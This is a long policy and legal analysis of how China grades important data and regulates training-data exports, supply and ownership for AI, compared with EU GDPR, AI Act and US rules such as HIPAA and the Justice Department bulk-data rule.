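Few applications have involved important data. According to CAC figures to March 2025, given in Huld's *China Clarifies Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules*, 44 of 298 completed assessments involved important data, and the CAC refused seven of those (16%). The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and the CAC allowed 325 (64%) to leave China. It must have approved some of the other 37 applications only in part, unless the seven it refused averaged about three times as many items as the rest.

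The figures do not show how many companies dropped an export before applying. Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the CAC approved more than 90% of exports of all kinds in 2024 and that most of the failures came from missing consent.

Personal information has separate export thresholds. A company needs an assessment if, since 1 January of the current year, it has exported the personal information of a million people or the sensitive personal information of 10,000. Shanghai regulators imposed the largest fine so far under the export rules on the travel company Ctrip, for exporting personal information without the required assessment (China Briefing, *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine*, 2026). In their announcement, the regulators did not explain exactly what Ctrip had done, and the breach they named did not concern the data's tier.

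### The free-trade zones' negative lists

Free-trade zones may publish a negative list of data that companies in the zone need clearance to export. Companies may freely export any other data in the listed industries. According to Huld, lists from zones in Tianjin, Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Hainan covered 17 industries by April 2025, and other zones could reuse them. Shanghai has since expanded its list (China Briefing, *Shanghai Data Export Negative List*, 2026).

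The lists matter beyond exports because they specify which data belongs in the tier. DLA Piper (2026) observes that most sector standards still offer general principles, but that the zones' lists are beginning to change this. Under Beijing's 2024 measures, officials survey what data businesses export, draw up a catalogue of important data, and then set the items and volumes for the kinds of export that businesses need most. They base the catalogue on the sector regulator's standard where one exists and on the city's reference rules otherwise. The lists exclude core data.

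Beijing's reference rules also classify audio and video as important data if their misuse could threaten "ideological security", one of the few cases where data grading overlaps with content control. A Beijing studio that sent such footage to a foreign developer of video models could therefore face an export assessment because of what the footage showed.

Newer measures extend Beijing's system beyond the free-trade zone to the city's wider zone for opening up services and add the police and state security bureaus to the agencies in charge. Companies file their documents online, and district officials review them within ten working days under the Beijing Municipal Government's *申报指南（2026版）* (2026). City agencies then review them jointly.

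The AI training data section of the Beijing Municipal Government's *负面清单（2025 版）* treats high-value research and development data as important if it bears on the industry's competitiveness. Its examples are algorithm source code, test data and "foundation model data" (基础模型数据). Audio, images and text are also important if their leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The section relaxes the thresholds for sensitive personal information that companies export for model training, algorithm development or product testing.

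| Type of training data | People covered before a CAC assessment, nationally | People covered before a CAC assessment, Beijing list |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Images | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Text | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Video | 10,000 | Not covered, so the national rule applies |

A company exporting data on more than 10,000 people but fewer than the Beijing threshold can use the CAC's standard contract or obtain a certificate instead of undergoing a security assessment. To qualify, it must process the data according to TC260's security requirements for generative AI. A developer therefore has to clean its corpus to meet the content rules if it wants to export the data more easily.

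### A foreign company fine-tuning in China

A German carmaker's Beijing subsidiary might fine-tune a driving model on sensor data from its Chinese cars. As long as the data stays in Beijing, the subsidiary is not exporting it, even if engineers fly in from Munich to work on it. Zhou reports that the CAC looks at where someone accesses the data, not at who employs them. If the same engineers query the database from Munich, the subsidiary is exporting data.

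The engineers will eventually want the fine-tuned weights at headquarters. Beijing's list for self-driving companies is unusually explicit that important data includes algorithm parameters, source code and training data that affect national technological strength, international competitiveness or the safety of the industry. A model trained on data from the subsidiary's cars could easily fit that description, so the company would be wise to seek an assessment before sending the weights home. Data from lawful road tests in Beijing's self-driving demonstration area may be easier to export, because it can leave without an assessment if the company has processed it as required and completed the filing.

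A national guide on vehicle data, issued by eight departments in January 2026, should also help. Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Han Kun explain in *行稳致远* that the 2021 vehicle provisions defined some categories only by the nature of the data, without thresholds or business context. Companies struggled to export even data with little connection to national security. The new guide refines the test for important data and exempts some kinds of export.

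Outside the car industry, it is less clear how the rules apply to model weights. For example, a foreign drug company might fine-tune an assistant on Chinese trial records and let its staff in Switzerland use it. If the staff looked up the records themselves, the law would treat that as an export, but the CAC's answers do not cover a model that has learned from the records and no longer has access to them.

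### A Chinese company training abroad

A Chinese developer that rents computers in another country has to send its training data there. The medical assistant's hospital records cover 600,000 patients, so exporting them would require an assessment whether or not the regulator had confirmed them as important. A power grid's load records identify nobody, so whether they need an assessment depends on their tier. They need one if the regulator has notified the operator that they are important. If the regulator has neither notified the operator nor published such a designation, the 2024 rule allows their export without one. Grading therefore has its clearest effect on exports of industrial data.

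Public web pages are general data, but a large crawl probably contains the names of more than a million people, which is enough to require an assessment before the data is exported. The developer might avoid the assessment by crawling the same Chinese sites from a server abroad. It is doubtful that this counts as exporting data from China, because the copy was never in the country, even though the people named in it were.

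The 2024 provisions deal more clearly with foreign users. Under Article 4, a company may bring personal information it collected abroad into China, process it there and send it back without an assessment, as long as it adds no personal information or important data from China. A company with users abroad could therefore clean their chats in China if it kept them apart from its Chinese users' chats. GB/T 45652 complicates this by requiring developers to mix foreign and domestic data in training, but the company could satisfy both rules by adding only domestic text that contains no personal information or important data.

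Developers that build their own data centres abroad may also have to deal with a 2026 outbound investment regulation that introduces security reviews and data controls, according to China Briefing's *China's New ODI Regulation* (2026).

### Releasing open weights

Anyone can download open weights, so publishing them makes whatever they contain available abroad. Chinese companies routinely publish the weights of models trained mostly on public text, and regulators evidently tolerate it. A model fine-tuned on important data, such as power grid load records, is a more difficult case.

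The first uncertainty is whether the weights have a grade of their own, because the national standard on derived data does not mention them. Beijing's phrase "foundation model data" could cover weights, but a note to the same section defines training data as the samples fed into a model, which would exclude them. If no authority has told the developer that the weights are important data, or published such weights as important data, Article 2 would seem to allow the release without an assessment. That would be odd if an attacker could extract the load records from the weights, because the records themselves could not leave China without an assessment.

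The assessment procedure also fits open weights badly. It covers how the foreign recipient will handle the data, but an open release has no particular recipient. The two-month period works only if a company can stop exporting when the CAC refuses, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Export control law may apply separately if officials regard the model as restricted technology, a caveat that Beijing's list includes for all its industries. A cautious developer would test how much of the graded data the model reproduces and ask the regulator before publishing.

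## Surveys and studies of data supply, and the policy response

Studies of data supply start with the companies and institutions that hold data and their reasons for not sharing it. Political scientist Lin Tao takes this approach in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* (2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. He describes China's training data as scarce, poor in quality and scattered, and blames business conditions, regulation and closed public data. He draws on laws, industry reports and individual cases but did not survey companies, so he cannot show how much each cause matters.

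### Business conditions

Training data is often made for one task and is hard to reuse, so shortages can arise without any legal cause. Lin cites an industry report that some automated-driving companies found only about 2% of their old road-test data still usable after they switched to end-to-end models, in which one network handles everything from camera images to steering. Reasoning models created a similar shortage because they need worked examples of step-by-step solutions, which older datasets seldom contained.

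Lin also blames how companies spend their money. Some large platforms put a model into games, social media and advertising as soon as it works, and the data they collect there is too poor to improve it much. Start-ups neglect the slow work of building datasets because their investors want quick returns, sometimes under contracts that make an equity stake work like a loan.

Lin also gives a reason not to blame regulation. He writes that companies will produce and trade good data, even if its legal status is doubtful, when the technical direction and the profit are clear and funding is secure. Regulation matters more, in his account, when they are unsure of the technology or the market. If he is right, a rule's effect depends heavily on the price of the data, and some data that the rules seem to hold back reaches developers anyway. Lin gives no figures for this grey trade. It probably involves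 web content and personal information more than important data, whose holders are often state bodies with little to gain from a risky sale.

### Rules that are hard to apply and short of detail

Lin's account of regulation mostly covers copyright and personal information. Chinese copyright law generally requires permission to use a work, and none of its thirteen kinds of fair use clearly covers training a model. In 2024 the academic database CNKI accused Metaso, an AI search company, of infringing its copyright. Metaso replied that it used only bibliographic entries and abstracts, which it considered fair use, but the legal threat still led it to stop including CNKI's content.

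On personal information, Lin sorts companies' complaints into two groups. The first is that the rules are hard to apply:

- Small companies cannot afford the internal controls and assessments that the rules require.
- Anonymising software misses unusual cases, so people have to check its work, and blurring images makes driving and robot models worse.
- Data passes through so many hands that a developer can rarely confirm that everyone in it consented.

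The second complaint is that the rules lack detail. They have no exceptions to consent suited to data collection and labelling, no technical standard for anonymisation, and no clear test of when a breach is "serious". As part of this complaint, Lin claims that only the vehicle sector had defined important data, which is the only time he mentions the data tiers in his criticism of regulation.

### Closed public data

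Public institutions hold much of the data that developers most want, including medical records, exam questions, court judgments, company registrations and library collections. Since 2020 local governments have set up data exchanges to sell access to such data and to match private buyers with sellers. Lin finds that the exchanges' compliance checks deter people from using them. One exchange lists only data that has passed its review and allows only trades with a stated use. A few make sellers store their data with the exchange in advance, and some sellers fear losing control of it.

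Each locality also sets its own prices and approval rules, which Lin compares to separately run toll stations along one motorway. A developer that wanted outpatient records from ten provinces might need ten approvals, and each province could grade the records differently, since Guangdong's voluntary guide has no authority elsewhere.

### Loose inputs, strict outputs

Lin mainly proposes regulating inputs lightly and outputs strictly (宽进严出). Regulators would relax the rules on a model's data and algorithms and concentrate on what the model does in use. A developer training a general-purpose model could keep some personal information in the corpus, or remove only direct identifiers such as identity numbers, as long as it managed the data safely and the model's outputs met safety requirements. The law would also extend fair use to text and data mining.

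Lin makes an exception for important data, so a developer whose corpus contains it would still have to perform all the usual duties. But he considers the tier too vague, and asks every sector regulator to publish a catalogue of important data or state that it has nothing to list.

The exception makes sense, because checking a model's outputs does little to protect important data. Someone who steals a power grid's load records from a developer's servers does the damage before the model answers any question. The output tests in GB/T 45654 could also miss a model that repeats such records. Strict output rules make more sense for copyright and privacy, where much of the harm comes from what the model reproduces.

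### What economists have measured

It is hard to find surveys that ask Chinese companies why they withhold data from AI developers, or whether a data grade ever stopped a project. Economists have instead looked for the effects of whole laws in company records. These records offer large samples but were not collected for this purpose.

Ma Congwen and Zhan Yong (2026) studied the Data Security Law in *数据安全监管与企业全要素生产率*, using 32,513 yearly observations of non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2014 to 2024. The law binds every company, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. Instead, they counted how often each company's annual reports from before the law took effect mentioned data security risks, such as leaks and tampering. They assumed that the law would have a stronger effect on companies with above-median counts, and used the difference-in-differences method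 to compare how the two groups changed after 2021.

Ma and Zhan measured total factor productivity, the output a company gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It rose more in companies that had often mentioned data risks. The coefficient was 0.099, or about 10% if the measure is logarithmic, as it usually is with this method. Those companies also applied for more patents, spent more on research and hired more graduates, and Ma and Zhan treat these changes as the ways the law raised productivity.

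The study's theory includes grading, on the argument that a company that has to sort its data learns which parts are valuable and uses those first. But the study has no data on whether companies graded their data or held important data, so its estimate is for the law as a whole.

Even that estimate may be too high. Companies that often mention data risks tend to be digital companies, whose productivity may have grown faster after 2021 for other reasons. Ma and Zhan found no significant difference in trend between the groups before the law, which makes this less likely. But the gain already appears in 2021, when the law was in force for only four months and companies had hardly any catalogues to follow. For high-tech companies the estimates add up to about 0.30, a rise in productivity of roughly a third, which is a large effect to attribute to a data security law. The Personal Information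 Protection Law also took effect two months later, and yearly figures can hardly separate the effects of the two laws, although Ma and Zhan add a control for it.

The sample also leaves out banks and Hong Kong-listed developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu. More basically, a company could become more productive while refusing to share any data with AI developers.

An earlier law seems to have had the opposite effect on younger companies. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou used the same method to study venture capital after China passed the Cybersecurity Law in 2016. The number of deals in the internet and software industries fell by more than 8% after the law passed and by more than 11% after it took effect in 2017, but changed little in other industries. The two results are compatible because a large listed company can spread the cost of compliance and may gain from tidier data, while an investor may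 see the same cost as a reason to avoid a start-up, which fits Lin's point about small companies.

Yang, Chen and Feng (2026) studied official trials in which some regions protected data as a form of intellectual property. They used a language model to identify listed companies' patents on data technology from 2015 to 2024. Companies in the trial regions produced significantly more of these patents, and the effect was stronger in state-owned companies and in those whose business is built on data. Clearer rights seem to encourage companies to invest in using data, but a patent on processing data is not evidence that anyone sold or shared the data.

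| Study | Rule | Comparison | Result | Separate estimate for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Zhan | Data Security Law, 2021 | Listed companies with many or few mentions of data risk | Productivity up by about 10% | No |
| Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou | Cybersecurity Law, 2016–17 | Internet and software ventures against other industries | Deals down by more than 8%, then 11% | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Trials of data intellectual property | Listed companies inside and outside the trials | More patents on data technology | No |

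### What kind of data is scarce

China does not lack raw data. According to the national survey of data resources cited by Zheng (2026), it had 2.09 zettabytes in storage in 2024 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), and 62.04% of that was in active use. The rest is not necessarily being withheld, since much stored data is old logs and backups that nobody needs. Zheng attributes the poor circulation of data to difficulties in establishing who has rights to it, pricing it, trusting the other party, and supervising the trade. If grading belongs under any of these, it is supervision.

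The supply of prepared datasets is growing fast. The National Data Administration (NDA) counted more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" in June 2025, totaling over 400 petabytes. A year later there were about 120,000, totaling over 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). The volume nearly quadrupled while the tiers were fully in force, so the tiers have at least not prevented growth. However, the totals do not show how many of these datasets are graded as important or how many are available to outside developers. Some of the growth may also come from relabeling old collections.

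Some of the data that developers want does not exist yet, and someone has to record it regardless of the grading rules. In June 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government published a list of datasets that companies in the city were looking for. It opens with data for robots and for "world models", which predict how physical surroundings behave. Companies asked for first-person video of hands handling objects, readings from the grippers of robot arms, and recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The rules do affect how such data is recorded, since one entry calls for faces and private areas to be masked.

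Synthetic data, generated by a model or simulation, can fill some gaps. Lin thinks it lacks the variety and accuracy to replace real data entirely, and cites research showing that models can deteriorate when trained repeatedly on other models' output.

### The NDA's plan for industry datasets

In April 2026 the National Data Administration (NDA) asked for comments on a plan to build datasets for particular industries, which CSET translated as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). CSET's translators describe data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, especially for systems that interact with the physical world. The draft proposes, among other measures, trials of data labelling, common quality standards, a national platform for listing datasets, and ways to price and pay for data. Government departments and state-owned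 companies would set an example by budgeting for data purchases. The draft never mentions core or important data, and the only system it calls "tiered and categorized" is one for evaluating the skills of data labellers.

The boldest proposal, item 15, was that the government would "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright" and explore flexible regulation of the training stage. Both ideas resemble Lin's. The final plan, dated 3 June and published five days later, drops the fair use commitment. According to Yicai, the NDA would instead promote the "orderly" use of copyrighted works in training and improve the arrangements for authorising use and sharing revenue. That sounds more like licensing than an exemption. Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) suggests that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property in AI data.

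Officials identified copyright as an obstacle to training and proposed to lower it, but could not agree to do so within two months. By contrast, neither the draft nor Yicai's account of the final provision describes grading as a problem to solve.

The plan does cover data that is likely to be graded high. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, counts nineteen sectors, including energy, health care and public security, and five newer fields such as automated driving. She also describes a technical standard from August 2025 that sorts AI datasets by the knowledge they contain. It rates encyclopedia articles and academic papers as low in sensitivity, and records from an organisation's internal business systems as highly sensitive. This scheme is separate from the legal tiers, so a dataset it rates as highly sensitive could easily be general data in law. But the internal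 records that the plan is meant to make available are also the most likely to contain important data.

Hoffman sees the plan as partly a means of control. The standards require datasets to exclude content that violates "socialist core values", and the state supervises the exchanges where they would be traded. The exchanges log each sale, and the Data Security Law requires them to give data to the police and state security on demand. A private company might reasonably hesitate to list its records there even if it owned them outright and knew their grade.

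### A state company for data

China National Data Group, which the state launched on 20 October 2026, may reduce this hesitation, at least among state bodies. China Daily lists its owners as the State Council, the authorities of the Xiong'an New Area near Beijing, the three big telecoms carriers, and the two companies that run the national power grids. Its general manager, Chen Ronghui, is a former deputy head of the NDA, and its chairman once ran China Unicom.

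Telecoms carriers and grid operators hold some of the data most likely to be classed as important, and they now own part of the company meant to put data to use. A developer could in principle train on their records inside that company's systems without receiving a copy. The grid operator would still have to assess the risk and sign a contract, but the contract would be with a company that it partly owns and that answers to the central government. The company has not announced any such service, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang gave it the usual official instruction to balance development with security.

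### The draft opinions of November 2026

The NDA set 6 December as the deadline for comments on its draft opinions on data rules for AI. Jiemian News published all twelve articles of the draft, four of which matter most for training data.

China separates the rights to hold data, use it and do business with it, and Article 1 of the draft applies this division to AI. Whoever has the right to use data may train a model on it, and whoever has the right to do business with it may supply it to others for training. These rights can come from collecting the data, deriving it from other data, buying it or licensing it. Any use must still respect the law, contracts and other people's rights. For example, a factory could train a model on its own machines' fault logs, but a hospital that lawfully holds patients' records would still have to respect their privacy.

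Under Article 4, if a contract does not specify how the buyer may use the data, the buyer could train on it or pass it on for training, within the law and other people's rights. This default would be valuable to a developer with hundreds of old purchase contracts written without AI in mind. Contractors would not benefit, because under Article 5 a company that processes data on a client's behalf needs the client's explicit permission.

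Article 4 would also help little with important data. The State Council's regulation already requires a company that shares important data or personal information to agree with the recipient on the purpose, method and scope of processing. A contract for the medical assistant's hospital records would therefore break an existing rule if it left out the purpose. The new default would mostly cover non-personal general data, such as machine readings or product catalogues.

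**Article 9** covers data that turns out to be faulty. A buyer of data with a registration certificate could point to the certificate as evidence that it took reasonable care, which might reduce its liability. If a compliance problem in the data comes to light after a company has built a model, the company could keep its rights in the model, provided it accepts its legal liability and breaks no other law. The article seems intended to reduce the risk, which MiniMax described to investors, that a court orders a developer to retrain its models.

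It is less clear whether the article would protect a developer that unknowingly trained on important data. Suppose a carmaker buys registered road footage and later learns that some of it shows the entrance to a naval base. The carmaker might keep its property rights in the driving model, but those rights would not entitle it to use or publish the model freely. Regulators could presumably still restrict the release of the model's weights if they decided that the weights could reveal the footage.

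Article 12 would require everyone who handles data under the opinions to follow the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, so the tiers would apply as before. The government would also guard against data poisoning, forgery and illegal exports. The opinions are policy guidance, so courts would not have to follow them if a copyright owner sued.

Other articles resemble parts of Lin's proposal. Article 7 would require AI companies to take reasonable steps against unlawful output, and those steps could count in their favour if the model caused harm anyway. Article 6 encourages them to offer money, other data or model access in exchange for good data, and to give creators free, high-quality AI tools.

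### Whether grading or ownership is the obstacle

The policy documents mostly support the view that ownership, copyright and price are the main obstacles. NDA officials devoted nearly all of the November draft to who may use data, what contracts mean, who pays and who is liable. If they had thought the tiers were keeping good data from developers, they could have proposed clearer catalogues for training or a quicker way to confirm a grade.

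However, the NDA's job is to increase supply, while the CAC and the sector regulators control the tiers. An NDA official who blamed grading for a shortage would be criticising other agencies' work, which may partly explain the NDA's silence. Lin's study is better evidence on this point because he was under no such constraint. He too focused mostly on copyright, privacy and fragmented public data, and he wanted to keep the duties on important data.

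Officials relaxed the export rules on important data from 2024, evidently because they accepted that unclear grading was obstructing exports. They have made no comparable change for training inside China, perhaps because companies there complain less about how grading affects training.

The argument that grading restricts data supply is strongest for public institutions. The April draft would excuse people from liability if they had acted diligently, which suggests that officials expect fear of blame to hold data back. A hospital director who is unsure whether a set of records counts as important data has little to gain by releasing it and could face an investigation. The director could refuse on grounds of patient privacy, and the role of grading would not appear in any record.

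The obstacle to supply probably depends on the type of data. For books and news archives it is copyright and price, and for robot data it is the cost of making recordings. Holders of hospital and grid records must first establish that they may sell them, and many never get to grading. If the NDA's opinions settle the question of rights, more holders will reach that stage, and disputes about grading may become more common.

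## The same training data under EU and US rules

Neither the European Union nor the United States grades all data by how much a leak could harm the country, so developers there can train on most factory or farm data without assessing that risk. If the company behind the medical assistant worked in either place with a similar web crawl, hospital records and chats, the hospital records would still be the hardest source to use, but mainly because of patients' rights.

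### Hospital records and chats under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since May 2018, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Article 9 bans the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include health, genetics, religion and political opinions.

The hospital records are still personal data about health, because their dates and districts would identify many patients even without names. The Lyon developer could hardly get explicit consent from 600,000 patients. An exception for scientific research depends on EU law or on national law, which varies between member states, and a regulator might not count building a commercial chatbot as research.

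Consent is easier to get for the chats, because the developer can ask its 60,000 users directly. But a user who describes her father's illness can't consent on his behalf, in Europe or in China.

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, should open another route to hospital records from March 2029. Hospitals will have to make records available through a public body, which can issue permits for purposes that include training algorithms. Developers will work on the records inside a secure system and may take out only results from which nobody can be identified. Patients can opt out. A French hospital director will need a legal reason to refuse to share records, whereas one in China can refuse out of caution. The regulation does not specify how a developer would prove that nobody can be identified from a fine-tuned model.

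### The web crawl and legitimate interest

Nobody can ask everyone named on 50 million web pages for consent. European developers rely instead on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that weighs a company's reasons against the rights of the people in the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how to apply it to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer has to pass three steps:

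1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational agent can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary. If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose as well, the developer fails here.
3. People's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's interest. Regulators consider, among other things, whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data.

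For the medical assistant's crawl, the second step would probably require the developer to drop sites that list people's addresses. The outcome of the third step is harder to predict, because someone who posted on an open forum might expect strangers to read the post but not expect a company to train on it. The developer can improve its chances by adding safeguards beyond those the law already requires.

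In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. But A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the EDPB left special categories of personal data out of its opinion, and a web crawl inevitably contains them. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* warns that a strict reading of Article 9 of the GDPR would make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

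A Chinese developer must keep the essay attacking one-party rule out of its training corpus because of what it argues. The GDPR does not restrict the essay for its argument, but a signed essay reveals its author's political opinions, so it falls into a special category of personal data. Because the author chose to publish it, the exception for data that people have manifestly made public probably applies. That exception would be harder to use if a newspaper had reported the author's views without permission.

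### The unfinished reform of the GDPR

A package called the digital omnibus would settle some of these questions. The AI part became law in July 2026, but the data part is still under negotiation.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a clause in the GDPR that would list AI training as a possible legitimate interest. The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first rejected it, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a compromise text of 21 May still left the clause out. The position the Council announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) includes it.

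The EU proposal would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, with safeguards and a right to object (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Special categories of personal data could remain in training data only if they were included incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. China's network data regulation is stricter about data that can't be deleted, because it lets a developer only store and protect it.

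The new exception would not help with the hospital records, because the developer collects them on purpose. An earlier paper from the Council of the EU limited the idea to "incidental and residual processing" with such cases in mind. Another clause might help a little. According to Cornelißen, it would mean that pseudonymised data does not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. A developer that received only diagnoses and birth years might qualify, but one with exact dates and districts probably would not.

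None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

### The AI Act's rules on training data

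The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, grades AI systems by their use rather than grading data. Article 10 sets data rules for "high-risk" systems. A chatbot that gives general health information is probably not high-risk. If its maker sells it to help doctors diagnose patients, it becomes medical device software, which is high-risk if it needs approval from an outside body, as it usually does.

The developer would have to document where its data came from and why the hospitals collected it, look for biases that could harm people, and fix gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the product's purpose. Records from twelve hospitals around Lyon might therefore be inadequate for a product sold in Greece, however secure they were.

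Developers of high-risk AI systems have more time to prepare than they expected. The AI part of the omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new high-risk deadlines as 2027 and 2028. The later deadline, in August 2028, applies to medical devices. The Commission may also limit Article 10 for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

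A new Article 4a lets developers of any AI system, high-risk or not, use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and must delete the special-category data afterwards. The medical assistant's developer could use patients' ethnic origin to check whether the assistant's answers were worse for some groups. The article does not give developers general permission to train on health records.

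Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, their developers have had to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' refusals to let others mine their works, and publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, the summary must list the top 10% of crawled domain names, ranked by how much text each supplied. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The medical assistant's crawl covers about 5,000 websites, so its developer would list about 500, or about 250 if it counted as a smaller company.

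The developer might not have to publish anything under EU rules. The European Commission treats a model that generates text as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ basic calculations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 50 million pages of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10²¹ calculations, or about a fiftieth of the threshold.

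Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the 10²³ that the European Commission uses as a guide for identifying general-purpose models. The estimate assumes six operations per parameter per token, with about 37 billion parameters used for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. Releasing the weights for free does not remove the duty to publish a summary of the training data. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to publish one for V3 because the model predates the rule, but newer general-purpose models must have a summary as soon as a company offers them in the EU. Europeans could therefore learn before the Chinese public which websites a Chinese model was trained on.

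The Commission has also said that, as a guide, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model takes on these duties itself if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Chinese companies have no comparable figure for when fine-tuning requires a new filing.

### How far the GDPR reduced firms' use of data

Economists have measured the GDPR's effect on data use more directly than anyone has measured the effect of China's tiers. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large global cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than if they had followed the American trend.

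The researchers estimated from these changes that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20% on average. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports their finding that total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. When Lin cites the study in criticising China's privacy rules, he mentions the fall of nearly a quarter in data use but not the small rise in production costs.

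The design is stronger than the Chinese study of the Data Security Law, which had no unaffected firms to compare with. But there are several reasons not to apply the 26% to China's tiers:

- The GDPR covers all personal data, while most of the important-data duties fall on a much smaller set of files.
- The largest GDPR fines are 4% of a company's worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The usual maximum for neglecting important data is 2 million yuan.
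- Some of the deleted data may have been old files that nobody needed, which would matter little for AI training.
- The figures come from before ChatGPT, when fewer firms saw their archives as training data.

These differences suggest a smaller average effect in China, though the effect on power grids or mapping firms could be larger. A Chinese cloud provider could test this by comparing storage at financial information companies with storage in other sectors before and after the June 2026 guide took effect.

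### American law, one kind of data at a time

The United States has no general federal privacy law. *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems under GDPR* (2019) contrasts the GDPR, which covers all personal data, with targeted American laws such as HIPAA for health and FERPA for education.

**Government information** is the exception, because federal agencies grade it. National security information is classified at three levels, much like China's state secrets. Below that is controlled unclassified information, which agencies mark because a law or policy requires its protection. A company that holds such information under a federal contract must follow the handling rules. If the medical assistant's developer fine-tuned a model for the veterans' health service on the service's own records, the agency would decide how to mark them.

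FIPS 199, a 2004 US federal standard, comes closer to Chinese grading. Agencies rate their information and information systems as low, moderate or high according to whether a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. They rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, as China's central bank partly does. The standard does not bind private hospitals or carmakers.

**The hospital records** come under HIPAA, which binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors. A hospital may give records to an outside developer without patients' permission once the data is "de-identified". One way to do this is to remove eighteen kinds of identifier. The Ohio records would not meet this standard because they include exact visit dates and home districts. The hospitals could delete both, which would make the records much less useful for tracking an outbreak but still useful for teaching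 a model which drug suits which diagnosis. Or they could hire an expert to certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

HIPAA generally stops applying after de-identification, whereas removing identifiers does not settle a dataset's grade in China.

The chats have less protection than the hospital records, even though they may contain the same diagnoses. HIPAA covers a chatbot company only if it works for a hospital or insurer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the company breaks its privacy promises, and some states go further. Washington requires consent to collect more consumer health data than a requested service needs. California lets people opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. Lin describes California's system as designed to promote the circulation of data, with lighter duties than Europe's.

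The web crawl raises few privacy issues under US federal law. California's privacy law also excludes information that people have lawfully made public. Copyright is the larger risk, and courts decide case by case whether training is fair use.

### The American rule closest to important data

On 8 April 2025 a Justice Department rule on Americans' bulk sensitive data took effect. It restricts deals that would give such data to six "countries of concern" or to companies and people tied to them. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macao), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Whether data counts as bulk depends on how many people or devices it covers over twelve months. If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest threshold among them applies.

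| Type of data | US threshold for "bulk" | A Chinese threshold for important data |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people | Almost any amount of human genetic data, in Guangdong's voluntary guide |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people | 100,000 people, for financial information services |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices | More than 100,000 people, for personal information in the vehicle sector |
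| Health data | More than 10,000 people | 100,000 people, in Guangdong's voluntary guide |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people | 1 million people, for transactions held by financial information services |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with device numbers | More than 100,000 people | 10 million people, for basic information held by financial information services |

Except for genomic data, the American thresholds are lower, but crossing them has narrower consequences. The Ohio developer could train on 600,000 patients' records at home without any duty under the rule, but it could not sell them to a developer in Hangzhou. If it hired a labelling firm in Chengdu, it would have to meet security requirements that keep the contractor from seeing usable records of identifiable people. De-identifying the data would not lift these restrictions, because the rule applies even to anonymised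 or encrypted data. The crawl would mostly be exempt, because the rule excludes information already widely available to the public.

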